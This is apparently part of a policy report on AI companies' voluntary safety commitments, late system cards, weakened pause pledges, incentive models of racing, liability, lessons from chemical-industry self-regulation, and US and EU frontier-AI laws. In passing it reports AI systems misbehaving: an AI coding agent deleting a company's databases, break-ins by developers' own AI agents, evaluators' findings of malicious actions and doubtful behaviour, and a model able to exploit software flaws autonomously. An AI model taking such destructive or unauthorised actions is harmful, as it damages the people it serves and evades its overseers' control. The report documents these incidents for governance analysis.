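METR's list records only whether a framework exists. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, compared the frameworks with every part of the Seoul promise and concluded that most signatories had fallen short. It named Meta among them, even though Meta had published a framework.

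The quality of the published frameworks varied widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on how well they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the median score was about 18%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since even a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score only 54%. But the assessment also found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Under the Seoul text, companies should set thresholds whose breach can be assessed.

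xAI replaced its draft in August 2025. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that the finished version would do very little to reduce risk. By the end of the year xAI (2025) had revised it again and stated that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI. From then on, a published framework was no longer good evidence that a company would keep a voluntary promise, because some companies also had a legal reason to publish one.

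Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected its evidence. This is the clearest broken promise in the record. Z.ai defers to government guidance on the most extreme risks, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and the company's leaders have often played down the risks the frameworks are meant to address.

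### Late and missing system cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public "preview" on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet, but did not publish a system card with it. On 2 April, Google DeepMind said that it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June.

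The card also drew criticism from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called it "meager". On 28 April Google added a mention of outside testers without naming them. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, Google did not reveal in any of its reports up to June who the testers were or whether any government had taken part.

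In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling them. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's statement that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through rigorous checks, some of them by the UK AI Security Institute. Google had given the institute Gemini 2.5 only after the model's launch in March. In April, a Google spokesperson had told Fortune that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate".

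Google has a reasonable defence on the delay alone. In 2023 it promised to publish a report on each significant new model, but neither that pledge nor the Seoul text sets a deadline. A company could also argue that a preview is not a full release, although anyone could use this one. In their letter, the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access and to commit to a timetable for its reports.

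The complaint about outside testing is stronger. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company may therefore use no outside testers, but it has to say so. Google did not answer when journalists asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and it did not confirm the British institute's involvement until late August.

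OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also from spring 2025, never got a safety report. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because its own o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. Skipping the report probably did not break either promise, since the 2023 pledge covered only models more powerful than those already available, and the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But customers got a powerful new model without a safety report, and OpenAI itself had judged that the model was exempt. OpenAI had less of an excuse earlier that year, when it released Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, weeks before publishing its system card.

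The longest of these delays involved xAI. Elon Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream on 9 July 2025, and xAI claimed that it beat its rivals on leading tests, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Eight days later, xAI had still not published a system card. The company did not respond to Nolan's questions for *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), but its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

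If Hendrycks was right, xAI had tested the model but did not report the results promptly. Without a prompt report, the public could not tell whether the model had been tested. xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, so the complaint against it rests on the less specific transparency clause in the Seoul text. The company has since made such reports part of its releases. A card by SpaceXAI, as the developer now calls itself, describes tests of Grok 4.6 on hacking, biology, mental health and resistance to jailbreaks.

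None of the three promises requires a company to publish a report before its own staff start using a model, so even a report published on time would have come after the 2026 break-ins.

### Weaker promises to stop

Companies have also changed their promises. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0 to February 2026, and Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

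Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause on its own if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that under the new policy, Anthropic would only consider a pause, and would decide partly based on what competitors were doing. One of the institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

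Anthropic was not the only company to change its commitments. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own.

The Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach if it explains why, so these revisions do not automatically break them. But companies also committed not to deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. The commitments make no exception for competition, so a company that released such a model because a rival had already done so would break them. A company that loosened its threshold first would be harder to challenge, since each company sets its own.

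The companies say publicly that a pause should be collective. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three said that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

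The companies have a serious argument for making their pledges conditional, since a careful developer that stops alone may leave the lead to a less careful one. But a conditional pledge is worth less to the public than an unconditional one, because outsiders can check whether a company has stopped but cannot easily check its private judgement of its competitors.

OpenAI has voluntarily slowed down at least once under its revised framework, by delaying GPT-6 Astra. But the framework's weaker promise gives more say over whether to slow down to OpenAI's leaders, who can override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

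### The latest company ratings

The Future of Life Institute published its newest ratings in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts in AI research and governance graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in those areas, with an A worth 4.0 and a C worth 2.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
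|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The index gives OpenAI's grade as C+ in one passage and C in its tables. Either way, the three leading companies are close together and far ahead of the rest. The risk-assessment column is the most relevant to testing because it covers the tests companies had carried out on their main models, not what they had promised. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the broadest range of risks. xAI's tests had "gaping holes", including a lack of results on whether its models could speed up AI research.

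The reviewers found three weaknesses even among the leaders. No company had run a controlled trial of whether its current main model makes people better at causing harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and some outside testers had accepted payment from the developer. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and it acknowledged that testers finished only after staff had used the model widely for a period.

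These grades have some of the same limits as the scores for the White House commitments. The institute relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies told it. It also acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered its survey, and the other four companies did not.

The institute's own views also affect the grades. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could test its models carefully and still lose credit for rejecting that policy. But these two indicators fall under information sharing, so they don't explain the low grades for risk assessment. The reviewers could also weigh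 the indicators as they thought best, which makes small differences between companies unreliable.

OpenAI's 83% on the White House commitments and its C from the Future of Life Institute measure different things, so they do not show a decline. Wang and colleagues gave credit for evidence that a company had met a promise, often a modest one. The institute's reviewers judged whether a company's practices were good enough for the risks, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade.

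### What companies have done without a legal duty

The voluntary system has also changed what developers do. No frontier developer had a published safety framework in the summer of 2023, but twelve had one by the end of 2025. Google DeepMind has since extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. Leading developers run bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and give independent groups access to models before release. Several also let CAISI test their models by agreement.

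Outside testing has sometimes produced results that were awkward for the developer. OpenAI published Apollo Research's doubts about Astra's good behaviour and the UK AI Security Institute's finding of malicious actions, although a company that wanted only favourable publicity could have withheld them.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, although no law required it to limit access. This is the best-known example of restraint by an AI company. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. It identified thousands of them, across virtually every major operating system and browser, and some runs cost less than $50.

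That decision is consistent with the Seoul promise to hold back a model when safeguards cannot contain its risks. Anthropic made the decision only two months after weakening its pledge to pause, so the policy change was a poor guide to what it did next. But the company also decided for itself how dangerous Mythos was, who could use it and when a version would be safe enough for the public. It did not have the final say over the successor, Claude Fable 5, because the Commerce Department ordered the June suspension within days of the release, citing national security.

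## Why might voluntary checks fall short even when companies mean well?

A company can want to test its models well and still have commercial reasons to do too little. A rival that skips tests may reach the market sooner, and buyers can rarely tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one. Much of the harm from a dangerous model also falls on people who never bought it. Reputation, lawsuits, insurance and demanding customers can each correct part of the problem without a testing law, but only under certain conditions.

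### Competition punishes the careful company

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to release a model. Thorough tests cost money and delay the release. The numbers in this table are illustrative. A higher number means a better result for the company, and the first number in each pair is A's.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping, because it can win customers while B is still testing. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. A does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma, both companies skip and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had tested.

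A penalty for skipping tests can change the outcome if the expected penalty, its size times the chance of being caught, is large enough. Skipping gains a company exactly 1 whether or not its rival tests, so testing is the better choice when the expected penalty is above 1. With a fine of 5 and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is only 0.5, and both companies would still skip. At a 30% chance, it is 1.5. Skipping then brings 2.5 against a rival that tests and 0.5 against one that skips, while testing brings 3 and 1. Lost customers or a lawsuit would have the same effect as a government fine if the expected loss were large enough.

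*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game. Each round, a company that develops unsafely earns 2.4 if its rival is safe and 2.0 if its rival is unsafe, while a company that develops safely earns 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company that has made more progress by the end wins a prize of 100. Unsafe choices do harm only later, through risk that builds up over the race.

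Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that choose how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. In the model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in this model, although its audits could still reduce risk.

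The leading developers test their models without a legal duty to do so, so the simple game does not fully explain their behaviour. Tests also help the company that runs them, for instance by finding faults that would annoy customers. Competition probably matters more when a bad result would mean a long delay. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public fits this pattern. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the filing that the company will accept evaluators working inside it whatever its rivals do, but still wants any slowdown to be collective.

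Companies also release models repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that skips testing. Suppose each company tests as long as the other does, and skips forever once it sees the other skip. Let *δ* be how much a company values the next round relative to the present one. Testing forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Skipping brings 4 once and 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Testing is at least as good if *δ* is 1/2 or more, so two reasonably patient companies could both keep testing without a regulator.

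That calculation assumes each company sees what the other did before the next round. If finding out takes *k* rounds, the condition becomes *δ*^*k* ≥ 1/2. If it takes four rounds, *δ* must be at least 0.84. Late or missing system cards therefore weaken mutual policing by making violations slower to detect.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a more realistic version with two companies. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and if the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),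 lasting mutual restraint is impossible. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one company would gain by changing its plan. Between the two values, either lasting restraint or permanent racing can be an equilibrium.

In one example from the middle range, both companies would be better off if both showed restraint. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races. A credible public promise might help most in this range, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Patience and faster safety research favour restraint, while a delay before rivals can see a company's newest models makes restraint harder.

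A company in such a race has a reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals. In June 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory pre-release testing by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article attributes this to both real safety concerns and business interests, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies.

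### Outsiders bear most of the harm

Suppose a test costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which $4 million would fall on the company and $46 million on strangers. The test is worth running overall, but the company would lose $6 million by running it. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and it can lead a company to test too little even if it has no competitors.

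The same Anthropic filing illustrates the difference between the two kinds of loss. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This does not prove that Anthropic neglects those risks, because such filings are meant to warn investors.

Liability is the usual answer to this problem. If victims can sue, the company bears some of the cost of harm to strangers. Even imperfect liability can make testing worthwhile. In the example above, the test pays for itself once the company expects to compensate outsiders for just over 13% of their losses. Liability works best when victims can trace the harm to one company and that company can afford to pay. For example, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's databases in nine seconds in April 2026, according to Infosecurity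 Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The victim knew immediately what had happened and which product was responsible.

Liability is less effective at deterring disasters than smaller harms. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its owners have no more financial reason to prevent $1 trillion of damage than $100 billion. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". People harmed by a biological weapon might also struggle to prove that a particular model had helped someone make it.

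Insurance could strengthen liability because insurers, with their own money at stake, can charge risky companies more, demand tests or refuse to cover a model. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, since market pressure already encourages companies to avoid harming their own customers. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that lawmakers make catastrophe insurance compulsory for a few major developers, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers own together.

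Such insurance is available today on nowhere near the scale needed. Insurers that specialise in AI believe the biggest developers are building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers a policy against model errors capped at $50 million. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers particularly fear many claims at once. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 linked claims from a single AI provider's error.

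Small insurance policies can still encourage testing, because insurers often simulate a model's use to estimate how often it will fail. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurance could also make the Accord more effective. If a company's internal team reported a safety problem, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the company's executives for personal liability. That would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but it might discourage staff from reporting problems.

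### Buyers cannot see how well a company tested

Suppose customers would pay $100 for a well-tested model and $60 for a poorly tested one, but cannot tell them apart. If half the models are well tested, customers might pay $80 for any of them. Testing costs a company $25 but does not let it charge more, so the company saves money by stopping. As more companies stop, the price falls towards $60. Customers would have paid $40 more for tests that cost $25, but no seller could prove it had done them. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

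Large customers can partly solve this problem. A bank can hire its own testers, demand an audit or write safety requirements into a contract. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which competing businesses build products on one provider's model. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the provider may still invest too little because it does not receive the full value of a safer model. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that pressure from customers won't always affect the company best placed to run the tests. Customers also care most about failures that affect them, such as leaked data, and a bank loses little if the same model helps a stranger to build a weapon.

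Careful companies can also benefit from a good reputation, provided that failures become public and people know whom to blame. But the blame often spreads to other companies in the industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, investors marked down the shares of electrical utilities as a group, according to research cited in Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. Anthropic has told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to agree on common standards, but it also means that a careless company bears only part of the damage it does to the industry's name.

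### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies faced this problem after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 their American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. It prescribed more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Companies set their own targets, much as AI companies set their own risk thresholds, and assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but it expelled none for this in the programme's first decade.

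In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied the chemical industry's voluntary programme using government pollution data from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In some of their statistical models, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. They therefore had little reason to think the programme had sped up members' progress, but only weak evidence that it had slowed it. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period.

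King and Lenox suspected that membership worked as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that companies that found pollution harder to cut may have been keener to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. They tried to correct for this, partly by using the characteristics of each company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Their 2013 results were even less favourable, with membership raising a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%.

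The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants before the researchers adjusted for differences between them, so the result depends heavily on those adjustments.

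The voluntary programme apparently worked better where the company itself stood to gain, which fits the argument about outside harm. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain that fewer accidents can lower a company's own liability and insurance costs, and that closer attention from managers can help prevent accidents. Cutting pollution, however, often requires expensive new equipment and may bring the company no profit.

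In response to criticism, the industry replaced its old codes with a new management system and added outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification may have had an effect too small to detect. But checking that a company follows its procedures may not help much if those procedures are too lax.

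The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that the trade association now has nearly 1,200 facilities under outside audit and that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It doesn't compare members with non-members, so we can't tell how much of that reduction came from the programme.

Self-regulation has a better record in American nuclear power. King and Lenox cite research crediting the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of a government regulator. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King's later summary from the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, concludes that effective programmes rely on impartial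 checks, and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

### How far the comparison carries

Companies can update voluntary standards quickly, because they usually know more about their own technology than regulators do and can replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature. This matters for AI because a test can become too easy within months. Flexibility helps most when companies want to test well but nobody yet knows the best method. If they have a reason to avoid the test, it is less useful, because they can loosen a voluntary standard as quickly as they can improve it. Several companies have loosened their promises to pause in this way. A law could also be flexible if it required testing but left the choice of methods to a standards body that can revise them quickly.

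Like Responsible Care, the White House Accord asks for management practices but sets no common limit on risk. It has included outside auditors from the start, but the chemical studies offer little evidence that auditors alone help much. The Accord has only six signatories, so they can watch one another more easily than the chemical association's roughly 160 members could. The nuclear industry was also small, but regulation shielded its companies from much of the competition that AI developers face.

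Voluntary checks may also work better against some kinds of harm than others. A break-in by a company's own AI agents is more like a factory accident, because the developer may face lawsuits and embarrassment. If a model secretly helps someone make a weapon, the harm is more like pollution, since it falls on strangers who may never trace it to its source. If the results from the chemical industry carry over to AI, voluntary checks should do more to prevent break-ins than to prevent secret help with weapons.

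AI companies also face some threat of regulation. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing", but members of Congress are drafting bills that would require independent evaluations and incident reports, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That threat could make companies take the Accord more seriously if they believe Congress might act.

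Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because American law had required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987, two years before the programme began. There is no comparable public record of the harm AI developers cause, so if the Accord were equally ineffective, outsiders might not be able to tell.

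## What do existing laws require before and after release?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and follow them, but none of these states sets a test that a model must pass. The European Union requires companies to test the most capable models, and it can restrict or withdraw a model that proves too dangerous. China comes closest to requiring approval, although its review mostly covers the content that AI services produce for the public.

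The table compares the main laws, and its second column shows which of the four duties each law imposes. From weakest to strongest, the duties are to publish, to test, to pass the tests and to obtain permission.

| Law | Main duty | Who it covers | Before release | After release | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Framework; report on each new model | Incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
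| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a framework, follow it and hire an auditor | As in California | As in New York | Incident reports within 72 hours; yearly outside audit | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |
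| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Test | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | Evaluation, red-teaming and risk reduction | Incident reports "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Pass | AI for listed uses, such as hiring, and in some regulated products | Check that the system meets the Act's requirements | Monitoring; incident reports, usually within 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher for most companies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
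| China, generative AI measures | Obtain permission, in practice | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and filing | Removal of illegal content, retraining and reports | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | 15 August 2023 |

### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations by a computer). Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier model developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

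A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also explain how it reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The law therefore covers the period before release that worried METR, but it only requires the company to describe its own approach.

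By the day it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The law treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A public preview like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably count as deployment, in which case publishing the system card weeks later would be illegal.

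The law concerns only catastrophic risk, which means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft, without meaningful human oversight
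- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, falls outside this definition.

After release, the developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

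The public will see little of this, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law and the office will publish only an anonymised yearly overview, starting in 2027. Outsiders won't be able to use the overview to compare AI companies the way King and Lenox compared chemical plants, although state officials could make that comparison privately.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company classed as "large", and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so these duties are barely mandatory by the definition used here.

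### Following a plan and passing a test

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and comply with its own framework. This makes previously voluntary commitments legally binding, but the company still writes them.

Suppose two companies run the same test for help with biological weapons, and both models score 60%. Under its own framework, Company A cannot release a model that scores above 50% unless it adds certain safeguards. Company B has committed only to having its managers consider the result. If both release their models without new safeguards, only A has broken the law, although the models are equally dangerous. If the law instead required models to pass the test, the state would set one limit for both companies.

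A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could loosen a threshold, release a model the next week and publish the new threshold afterwards. It would still have to summarise its assessment on the day of release, and it could not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. But under this law, Anthropic could weaken its pledge to pause as long as it published and explained the change.

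Requiring companies to follow their own published safety frameworks can reward vagueness, because a company that promises nothing specific has little to violate. But publication also gives companies a reason to be specific, since customers and journalists can compare the frameworks, and an unusually empty one may embarrass the company that wrote it.

Legislators first considered stronger requirements. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests for some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI and other large companies had opposed the bill. The legislature then narrowed SB 53 in response to opposition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes included dropping the independent audits that would have been required from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100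 million.

The best defence of this approach is that nobody yet knows which test a legislature should require. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad methods, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the results, and the government checks their claims.

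The checking is the less developed part. The Carnegie report recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also lists basic questions officials still have to settle, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework must be. Its contributors know the subject well, but some are no longer outsiders. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

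### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature initially passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This was close to requiring models to pass a safety test, although a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable.

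Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law has no such prohibition and closely follows the text of California's. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

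New York is still stricter than California in some ways. A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the details and can add reporting requirements without a new vote in the legislature.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not test results. The text gives the office no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

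Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify a yearly audit by an independent third party as the law's main novelty. The disclosure statement requirement and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

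The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates its final passage, describes how the audit would work. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying or limit note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with any permitted redactions, whereas the White House Accord does not require publication.

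*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that auditors check whether a company complies with its own standards. An audit could therefore catch a company that skipped a promised test, but a company with lax standards could still pass. Outside certification in the chemical industry had the same weakness. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy lobbying by the AI industry.

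*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks, which also feature in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Because the state laws are similar, companies don't have to write a different safety plan for each state, but the laws also have the same gaps.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems with high-risk uses. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users.

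Developers of these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. They must also secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble calls for evaluation particularly before a model first goes on the market.

The EU AI Act does not set a score that a model must reach. A code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail for companies that choose to sign it. A signatory defines its own levels of risk, promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, and sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. This resembles the American frameworks, but European law requires the testing itself, so a company must still test if it writes a weak framework or refuses to sign the code.

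The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, including by accessing the source code. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company does not need the Commission's permission before releasing a model. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

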